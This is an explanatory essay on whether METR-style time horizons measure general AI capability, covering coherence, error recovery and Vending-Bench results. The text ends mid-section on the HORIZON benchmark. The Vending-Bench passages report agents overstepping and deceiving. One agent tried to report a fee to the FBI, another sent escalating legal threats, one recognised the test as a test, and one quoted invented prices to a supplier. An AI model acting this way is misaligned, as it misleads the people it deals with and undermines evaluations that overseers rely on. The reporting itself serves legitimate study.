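# Task length as a measure of general AI capability: coherence, error recovery and what the measure misses

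## What task length, time horizon and generality mean

Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. Since 2025, researchers have used it to measure AI capability, reporting the length of the tasks a model can complete rather than its score on a test. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR plots the task lengths that successive models can handle against the models' release dates, and the lengths have grown exponentially.

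Generality is the breadth of what a system can do, which is a different quantity from the length of any one task. Many people who see the chart infer one from the other, usually with a claim like "this model completes week-long tasks, so it is close to general." "Week-long" here is shorthand for a statistical estimate from one particular collection of tasks.

### Human time, steps and running time

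The systems being measured are agents, which are AI models that act in a loop, using tools and seeing the results of their actions. Suppose an agent rebuilds a company's billing software in three hours, taking 400 actions such as opening a file or running a test. An experienced engineer would need 40 hours to do the same job. The task length is 40 hours, the agent's running time is three hours, and its 400 actions are called steps.

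METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. METR does not use the agents' running time to calculate the time horizon.

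A report that an agent "worked for thirty hours without help" is weak evidence about task length, because an agent stuck in a loop can spend thirty hours on a ten-minute job. Step counts are no better, since one short program can replace a hundred manual edits.

METR also requires a long task to be self-contained work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one without speaking to each other. METR measures length in working hours and counts a month of work as 167 hours, so "a week" means about 40 hours.

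### How METR estimates a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR first hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years of experience, and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the arithmetic mean is five.

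The measure leaves out failed human attempts, and on the two collections of longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, and found that accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

The people also started each task without prior familiarity with it. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the code may need far less time. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors and maintainers fix issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

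With the human times in hand, the researchers run an agent on every task several times (eight in the original work, six now) and score each run as a success or a failure. They then fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task length, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential equals one, and P is one half, so the time horizon is the task length at which the agent's fitted success rate is 50%. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, P depends, for a given b, only on the number of doublings between t and h.

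Take an agent with a horizon of eight hours, and set b at 0.6 for illustration. A two-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the term in the exponential is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the agent succeeds about 77% of the time. A 32-hour task, which takes a person most of a working week, is two doublings above the horizon, and the agent succeeds about 23% of the time. "It can do eight-hour tasks" is a poor description of this agent because it leaves out the failures on shorter tasks and the successes on longer ones.

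The same curve gives horizons at higher success rates. For this imaginary agent, the 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. This is in line with real data, in which Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The imaginary agent's 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because, it says, measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a single broken task could distort the result.

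A 50% success rate can combine tasks an agent always completes, tasks it always fails and tasks it sometimes completes. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. It reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps with the mixed tasks but not with the ones the agent always fails.

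The formula makes the questionable assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve that doesn't require this. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal gains in ability.

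### The tasks and the current figures

A time horizon is specific to a task suite, the fixed set of tasks METR uses to estimate it. The original suite had 170 tasks in three parts. HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks, from one minute to 30 hours long. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research-engineering problems, each eight hours long. The remaining 66 were single steps of a software developer's work that take up to 30 seconds, written so that very early models could pass some tasks.

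The shortest tasks take seconds. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics processors to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with the goal of making it thirty times faster. A computer program scores every task.

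METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, under the name Time Horizon 1.1, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had human timings for only five of those 31; the other lengths are estimates. The change of suite alone lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

The estimates also get vaguer as the horizons get longer:

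| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had few very long tasks, their lengths were more often guesses, and the newest models passed most of the tasks, so the results barely distinguished strong models from one another. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above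 16 hours was unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The headline figures became public through The Information, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays its account. According to that account, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and the length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The "week-long tasks" in the claim come from these figures.

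Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so an error in them would also make the horizon wrong. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the recorded human times in METR's analysis were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. A horizon of one 40-hour week could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

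The doubling time is more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Kwa and colleagues had already explained why. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' results together, which changes the height of the trend line much more than its slope.

The slope depends on which years are fitted. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the enlarged suite, with an interval of 107 to 161. Press accounts that attribute "every four months" to the original chart are giving roughly the later figure; the 2025 paper reported seven months.

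"This model completes week-long tasks" means roughly that, according to METR's curve, the model has an even chance of completing self-contained technical tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that would take a skilled newcomer about 40 hours. The true figure could be half or double that. This is an impressive result, but it covers a fairly small part of intellectual work, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

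### Generality as breadth

Generality is the range of cognitive work a system can do at a given level of skill. A chess program that beats every human has great skill but almost no generality. A capable office temp is more general, with moderate skill across many jobs.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave this distinction its standard form in 2023, in *Levels of AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They placed AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. They defined generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

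*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists five levels of depth above "no AI". The lowest is "Emerging". A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Breadth is either narrow or general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counted as a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. The general chatbots of 2024 were only Emerging.

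*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and proposed five degrees, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. Their objection matters for the claim about week-long tasks because "close to general" makes sense only if generality comes in degrees, and anyone who uses the phrase should explain what those degrees are.

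In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. To measure this, they test ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of mental testing: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, and a score of 100% is AGI.

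GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, with zero in four of the ten abilities, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) repeats the 58% figure but criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for using a plain average, which lets a system make up for a missing ability with high scores elsewhere. A system with full marks in five abilities and zero in the other five would score 50%, the same as a system half as good as an educated adult at everything. Most people would call only the second system general, and would want to see the ten scores as well as the total.

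Neither definition uses task length. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, a model whose software horizon grows from a day to a week has become deeper at software, but testing it on other kinds of task is necessary to find out whether it has also become broader. Richard Ngo's notion of a t-AGI, a system that beats most human experts given time t on most cognitive tasks, combines task length with breadth, but showing that a system meets this definition still requires testing it on many kinds of task.

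### Coherence and error recovery

People who infer generality from task length usually have in mind two abilities that long tasks seem to require and short ones do not. METR's early observations give this idea some support. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step.

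Coherence means keeping one's actions consistent with one goal, one plan and an accurate record of what one has done. Consider somebody moving house. They book the van for Saturday, tell the landlord Saturday, and remember on Friday night that they have already sold the sofa and need not measure the new stairwell for it. Each of these acts is trivial, and the difficulty lies in making them agree with each other over several weeks. (The "coherence" in the title of *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* is something else, namely balance among a system's abilities.)

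Error recovery means noticing one's own mistake, finding its cause and repairing it before the task fails. A traveller on the wrong train to a meeting sees an unfamiliar station, realises that they misread the platform number, and gets off at the next stop to find a new connection. All three parts are necessary. If the traveller blames the unfamiliar station on a diversion, they will stay on the train, and if they understand the mistake an hour too late, they will miss the meeting.

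A person can be coherent without being good at error recovery, or the reverse. They may consistently follow a plan after it has stopped making sense, or fix each mistake quickly but forget the purpose of the whole job. Some work needs both abilities at once. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, and understanding that fault requires remembering earlier attempts.

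## The argument that long tasks require general ability

Written out as an argument, the inference from long tasks to general ability has three premises:

1. An agent cannot complete long tasks without coherence and error recovery.
2. Coherence and error recovery serve all kinds of work, including kinds that the task suite leaves out.
3. When measured task lengths grow, they grow because agents have become better at coherence and error recovery.

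If these premises are all true, an agent whose horizon on software tasks grows from a day to a week has probably also improved at law, medicine and event planning. But any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true. For example, the agent might be able to correct its mistakes only where it can run a test and read the error message, or its horizon might have grown because it learned more about graphics processors.

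### Ngo's t-AGI

Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of grading AI by human working time to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was then at OpenAI. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo defined the t-AGI, which beats most human experts given time t on most cognitive tasks. The limit applies only to the humans, and the AI may take as long as it needs. His examples run from one second to one year:

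| Time t | What a t-AGI would have to do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects in images, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts, blur an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions, do therapy |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, run experiments, review scientific papers |
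| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise large projects, become proficient in a new field, write an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

His first reason for ordering tasks this way was that coherence over time is very hard. Humans still struggle with it, he wrote, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it. (One reader replied that modern planning depends on abstract thinking, which people have had for only about 50,000 years. Evolution may have had little time to improve it, in which case human difficulty is weak evidence about AI.) Language models have the added problem that the longer an episode runs, the less it resembles their training data. An agent's record after ten actions looks much like many coding sessions on the internet,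 but after a thousand it consists mostly of the agent's own work, including its odd choices, and the training data may contain nothing quite like it.

Ngo's other main reasons are that training on long tasks takes more computing power and that it takes more real time, so developers can gather fewer examples.

These are good reasons to expect AI systems to master short tasks before long ones, but they don't show that mastering long tasks in one field leads to ability in others. Ngo didn't need to show that, because his definition already requires breadth by including "most cognitive tasks". Even a 1-hour AGI has to diagnose patients and do therapy. A time horizon doesn't require breadth, so an agent can have a week-long horizon on METR's suite without ever having worked with a patient.

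### Length as a measure of difficulty

Ngo's point about cost resembles an earlier idea from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines. Cotra used the term "effective horizon length" for the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, quotes this definition and notes that it differs from the one in use now. Cotra's quantity describes a training problem. A model that predicts the next word gets immediate feedback, while the founder of a company may wait years to learn whether an early decision was wise. Rare or noisy feedback also lengthens the horizon, so a short task can have a long effective horizon.

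The group uses Cotra's idea to explain why AI systems were so much worse at long tasks than at short ones. Developers trained the systems overwhelmingly on next-word prediction, with a small share of short coding problems and essays. They could not add a billion ten-hour video games, because playing them would take ten billion hours.

Forecasters disagreed about how much practice on long tasks a model needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of AI 2027, wrote in the comments under Ngo's post that training mostly on short tasks and then adding a little practice on longer ones would be enough. He put the computation needed for AGI at around 10^29 operations and took Cotra's estimate to be around 10^36, ten million times more. If Kokotajlo is right, long tasks mostly use skills that short tasks already teach. That would give some reason to hope that skills also carry over between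 fields, but it would make the ability to do long tasks a less special achievement.

METR uses task length for another purpose, to rank tasks by difficulty. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained the choice in *47 – David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. He wanted a measure that would reflect AI models' failures at everyday tasks. The usual way to show that one AI is smarter than another is to find questions that fewer and fewer people can answer. The models of 2025 ranked very high by that standard because they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. METR times only experts, so that differences in expertise mostly don't affect the measured length. That length should then be closer to a measure of "agency", or very roughly of the number of actions a task requires.

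The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes about a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, although far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Judged by length, the two problems are equally hard, which is more or less what Rein intends.

Rein was less keen on using people's success rates. These depend heavily on who attempts the task, and a failure may only mean that someone got bored, had never used a particular tool, or quit early for a task more likely to earn a bonus. He had also become pessimistic about counting actions directly, although that would be closer to what he wants to measure. He told AXRP that METR had by no means tried every alternative.

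Measuring task length by timing experts doesn't completely remove the effect of expertise. One long task in METR's suite is to find two inputs that give the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old function for scrambling data. The solver has to know the published attacks on MD5 and work out how to adapt them. Rein describes the task as requiring more expertise than action. Passing it shows that an agent knows some cryptography, but may show little about its coherence.

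### Whether the abilities carry over

AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) gives the clearest case that skills transfer between kinds of work. Lifland, a forecaster and another of the scenario's authors, uses "long-horizon agency" to mean noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking a problem down, telling whether one is making progress, and switching approach when one isn't. These skills help with many kinds of tasks and at many steps within a long task. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's view in 2024 was that AI systems were already very good at the things that didn't involve long-horizon agency. If that was right, agency was the last major ability they lacked, and progress on long software tasks was almost automatically progress toward general ability.

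AI Futures Project uses Mark Zuckerberg as an example. He spent twenty years building Facebook, and at each stage he had a manageable task, such as programming the website, raising capital or hiring people. Memory, organisation, planning and the ability to learn new skills let him treat a huge project as a series of small ones. But he still needed to know how to program, pitch to investors and hire, and someone who can plan but lacks those skills has to learn them.

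METR's measurements mostly leave out the learning of a new profession, because METR starts the clock after the person has learned it and designs most tasks to need little background. Yet a person can learn a good deal in a month. Ngo lists becoming proficient in a new field among his one-month tasks, and Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. Task length would be excellent evidence of generality if the suite's long tasks consisted of learning unfamiliar professions.

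Error recovery is limited by knowledge of the subject, because noticing a mistake requires knowing what correct work looks like. A good programmer who sees at once that a function returns the wrong value may read a lease five times without spotting a clause that would ruin the tenant. Errors in code are also easier to find than errors in a lease, because they can make the program crash or print an error message.

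The belief in transfer probably owes a lot to experience with people. Employers hire someone for years on the strength of a week-long work trial, and this works tolerably well because human abilities tend to occur together, so a small sample of work is informative about the rest. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, a post on LessWrong, points out that AI systems could already do plenty of work trials but not nearly as many of the jobs. Similarly, a person's IQ score has some connection with their career, whereas a model's score had almost none with its economic usefulness. Anyone who treats an AI's software horizon as informative about its other abilities is assuming that those abilities occur together too, which is the point in dispute.

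The remaining claim is that horizons grow because coherence and error recovery improve. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to improvements in reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. They based this on reading records of agents' runs and did not measure how much each improvement contributed. Reliability and adapting to mistakes fit the argument well, but tool use fits it less well because part of that improvement was in formatting commands correctly, which GPT-3 struggled to do even with explicit instructions.

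They also suspect that growth since 2024 is partly due to training that rewards models for completing tasks with many steps. Rein acknowledges that developers have concentrated on software, which may make AI look more capable than it is in other fields. He replies that if the training methods are general, developers may find it fairly easy to apply them to those fields. This is plausible, but a long software horizon would then show that a developer could train a model to do long legal work, not that the present model can do it.

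### The pool of requirements

There is another route from length to generality, and it doesn't mention coherence at all. Think of a task as a series of things the worker must be able to do, such as reading a log file or setting up a database. Longer tasks contain more of them. Suppose an agent can meet a share c of all the requirements in some large pool, each task draws n of them independently at random, and failing any one means failing the task. The chance of success is then:

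P(success) = c^n

An agent has an even chance of completing a task when c is 0.933 if n is 10, and when c is 0.993 if n is 100. If each requirement takes a person 24 minutes, the task with 10 requirements takes four hours and the task with 100 takes a 40-hour week. An agent whose horizon grows from four hours to a week has therefore cut the share of requirements it can't meet from 6.7% to 0.7%. At 6.7%, it would have completed about one week-long task in a thousand.

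In this model, a long task is like an exam with many questions on different topics, where one wrong answer means failing. Passing half of such exams is good evidence that a candidate has few gaps.

However, long tasks reveal gaps only in the pool of requirements they draw from, and that pool may cover only one field. An agent with a week-long horizon on METR's suite might meet 99.3% of the requirements of technical work and none of the requirements of nursing. If technical work accounts for a twentieth of everything people need to be able to do at work, an agent that could do nearly all of it and nothing else would have a c of about 0.05 for work in general. It would fail practically every task that drew ten requirements from across all fields.

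The assumption that requirements are independent is also doubtful. Someone who spends a week converting a hundred similar files faces the same ten requirements repeatedly. An agent that can meet a requirement once can probably meet it again, so a c of 0.933 would be enough for an even chance of completing the week's work. Such a task requires much less breadth of ability than its length suggests.

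The philosopher Toby Ord analysed METR's data with a similar model, in which an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal error for each unit of human working time. Rein told AXRP that this model predicts success and failure well, although METR's logistic curve fits better. If success falls as c^n, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Rein tentatively suggested that the logistic curve fits better because the suite mixes different kinds of task, which may carry different risks of failure.

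The pool model and the argument from coherence also differ on what has improved. An agent could raise c from 0.933 to 0.993 by learning many facts about databases, without getting better at keeping to a plan. Someone who cites both for the same rise in task length is giving two explanations, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Even if every long task requires coherence and error recovery, and AGI presumably does too, a system could have both abilities and still not be general. Similarly, surgeons need steady hands, but a watchmaker's steady hands don't qualify him to perform surgery.

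Chess is a real example of a long task done without general ability. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports Tamay Besiroglu's calculation of what time horizons would have been if researchers had based them on chess. Programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones would have horizons of decades. The conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, as the article notes, but those programs clearly did something that takes people hours of concentrated thought, and they could do nothing else. The article warns against reading METR's results as "AIs can do most tasks that humans can do in 1 hour", an interpretation its author had seen on Twitter.

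Outsiders sometimes credit METR with larger ambitions than its paper states. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay on the measure, describes METR's hope as an "omnibenchmark" that could grade roughly any model on roughly any task. In the paper, Kwa and colleagues write that their forecasts concern AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is not the same as a 1-month AGI. They add that such an AI may be significantly generally capable, given past correlations between different areas of AI performance. This is reasonable, but the inference depends on those correlations. A high score on any test that correlated equally well with performance in other areas would support the same conclusion, whether or not its questions took long to answer.

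### The long book and the new lidar

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments under Ngo's post that two tasks of the same length may have little else in common. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of a strange new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Nothing on the internet closely resembled it, so he had to develop his own concepts for how it behaved. By the end, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad effects and start proposing remedies.

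Byrnes compared a month of new lidar research with summarising a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person about a month. He thought AI would manage the book soon, if it couldn't already, but that the research was "forever beyond" large language models. His reason was how the person spends the month. One can partly divide up the work of following a very long plot and do it in parallel. In the lidar research, Byrnes was building a web of new concepts from scratch, each tied to many of the others.

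Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that it would master them closer together in time than someone who ignored task length would expect. He also disputed the example. He said AI would soon write passable summaries of very long books, because summaries improve gradually with skill and even a mediocre one has some value. He expected AI to take significantly longer to beat the summary a median expert writes in a month, because that expert would also be exploring many connected concepts.

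This is a good reply, but it makes the length of a task depend on how strictly someone marks the result. Ngo brings the two tasks closer together by raising the standard for the summary until writing it resembles research. Whoever writes the scoring program for a task suite has to set that standard in advance.

The inference depends on whether AI systems master tasks of equal length in different kinds of work at about the same time, as Ngo expected, and not on Byrnes's 2023 forecast about lidar. If they do, the length of the tasks they can complete in one kind of work is a useful guide to the others, but if the dates are years apart, it is a poor guide, however impressive the longest task on the list is.

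### Infinite horizons and very long projects

Another argument begins with a hypothetical AGI that completes every task expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 80%. Its success rate would not drop below 80% at any task length, so its 80% time horizon would be infinite. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if anyone builds such a system, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because a number that keeps doubling at a steady pace never reaches infinity. They gave the idea one paragraph because, as one of the researchers explained in the forum discussion of *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a forecast based on it seemed too speculative for an academic paper.

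Lifland relies on the same argument. On the AXRP podcast, he described a related intuition that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many different skills, while going from a 100-year project to a 500-year project requires few new ones, because anyone who can manage a 100-year project already has the necessary agency.

Critics doubt even this direction of the argument. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* objects that it begs the question, because slow growth in horizons could equally mean that superintelligence is out of reach on the current path. A superintelligence might also have a finite horizon, such as a million years. Another LessWrong post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, bases its objection on c^n. Long tasks take longer partly because they are harder and partly because they have more steps. Greater intelligence can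 overcome the difficulty, but if each step carries any risk of an error that the agent never repairs, the chance of success still tends to zero as the steps accumulate, so the horizon stays finite.

In an AXRP interview, Filan raised a stranger problem. METR's times come only from people who succeeded, so if only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour, the task counts as one hour long. An AI that completed 30% of such tasks would have a horizon below one hour on them, even though it outperformed nearly everyone. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive. He prefers to pick one suitable person for each task and assume that they would eventually finish it.

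Even if AGI requires an infinite time horizon, a system can have an infinite horizon on some task suite without being AGI. A spreadsheet program can add up a column of figures that would take a clerk a lifetime, so its horizon on a suite made up entirely of sums would have no practical limit. Lifland's intuition about skills is also a problem for people who infer generality from the time-horizon chart. If few new skills separate a 100-hour task from a 1,000-hour task, an agent can make that jump while gaining very little breadth.

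Very long tasks may not even be single tasks. Ngo himself remarked that projects longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always break down into parts that don't require full knowledge of the whole. Cotra developed this point in March 2026, arguing that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long software project divides fairly well. She suspects that most projects of many months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers, and longer projects would require no more coherence from any one agent. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from a feel for the whole that never gets into the written plans, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do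 without it might itself take two months. Epoch AI makes the same point with the absurd example of someone who automates every one-second task and expects the whole economy to follow. Dividing up a project is therefore part of the work, and often the part that needs the most coherence. If agents complete a months-long project that an engineer divided up beforehand, much of the coherence was the engineer's.

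## Do agents lose coherence as tasks get longer?

An agent working through a long project that no engineer has divided up can fail because it loses its plan, its goal or its record of what has happened. It can also fail because one step is too hard for it. Finishing long tasks is evidence of coherence only if incoherent agents would usually fail them, so it matters which of these causes is common.

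### Telling lost coherence from a hard step

Both causes lower an agent's success rate on long tasks, so the success rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart. To separate them, researchers can make the task longer while keeping each step equally difficult, then read the records of the failed runs.

An agent that loses coherence can do every step of a task separately but gets some of them wrong late in a run, typically by contradicting something it did or read earlier. If a step is beyond the agent's ability, the agent will fail at about the same place in every run and will also fail that step as a separate task.

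Success also falls with length when neither of these happens. By the c^n formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks, even if it never loses coherence. If the same agent completed only 10% of the 100-step tasks, its errors would have to become more frequent during the run. It would then make sense to look for a lost plan or an effect of earlier mistakes on later ones.

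### A simple shop, run for months

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built a test made almost entirely of easy steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine, $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. The agent has to find wholesalers, email them orders, stock the machine, set prices and collect the takings. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is what the business is worth at the end. Each model had five runs.

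One person also played for five hours, got through 67 simulated days and finished with $844. At that pace a simulated year would take about 27 hours, so "running a business for a year" has a task length of three or four working days.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907, while the other seven models all averaged less than the person. Sonnet's runs varied widely. In the best, it tracked each product's stock and average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends, but in another it sold nothing.

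The bad runs usually began with the same small misreading of a delivery date. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told its helper, a second agent that handled the physical jobs, to restock the machine, but the goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited or checked the inventory again that evening. In a run of about 18 simulated days, Sonnet instead looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats over goods that had already arrived, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. One o3-mini run ended with about 1,300 messages in which the model typed its commands as ordinary text, so none of them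 took effect.

Whether these runs count as lost coherence depends on whether one looks at the first mistake or at what the agent did afterwards. The agent first misread a delivery date, which it could also do in a ten-minute task. The business failed because the agent then stopped trying to sell drinks, and a ten-minute task would have ended too soon to show that. The model was also capable of every step, since it ran the same shop well on other attempts. On balance these are fair examples of lost coherence, although better error recovery would have prevented most of them.

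### What current models score

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives the agent better tools for notes and reminders, and the score is now just the bank balance at the end of the year.

Vending-Bench scores have risen quickly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the best Grok score rises from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short item from a Chinese AI news outlet, lists the November standings.

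| Model | Average balance after a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 新智元 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Andon Labs |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 新智元 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs |

Coherence has improved on this kind of task. Andon Labs reports that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the leading models in the 2025 study became less active as the months passed.

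The best models also get good prices, which makes the balance hard to read as a measure of coherence. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth partly because it placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and haggled so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. According to 新智元, it also recognised the test, recalled the paper about it and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. Its memory was poor as well, but the balance doesn't show how much each weakness cost. Claude Opus 5.5 once quoted invented prices to a new supplier, which matched them, and this raises the balance without any improvement in coherence.

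Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. The top model makes about a quarter of that, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from lost plans and how much from poor bargaining. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending benchmark, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Andon Labs remarks that models misremember prices "all the time", which suggests that their record-keeping is still imperfect.

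### Making the same task longer

Every run of Vending-Bench 2 has the same target length of one year, so the benchmark can't show the task length at which agents start to fail. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that deliberately varies task length.

They measure a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need to finish it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, regardless of how many actions a real agent takes. They measure nesting depth separately, by counting the sub-goals and decisions nested inside one another. A list of steps in a fixed order has a depth of 1, while "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of 3.

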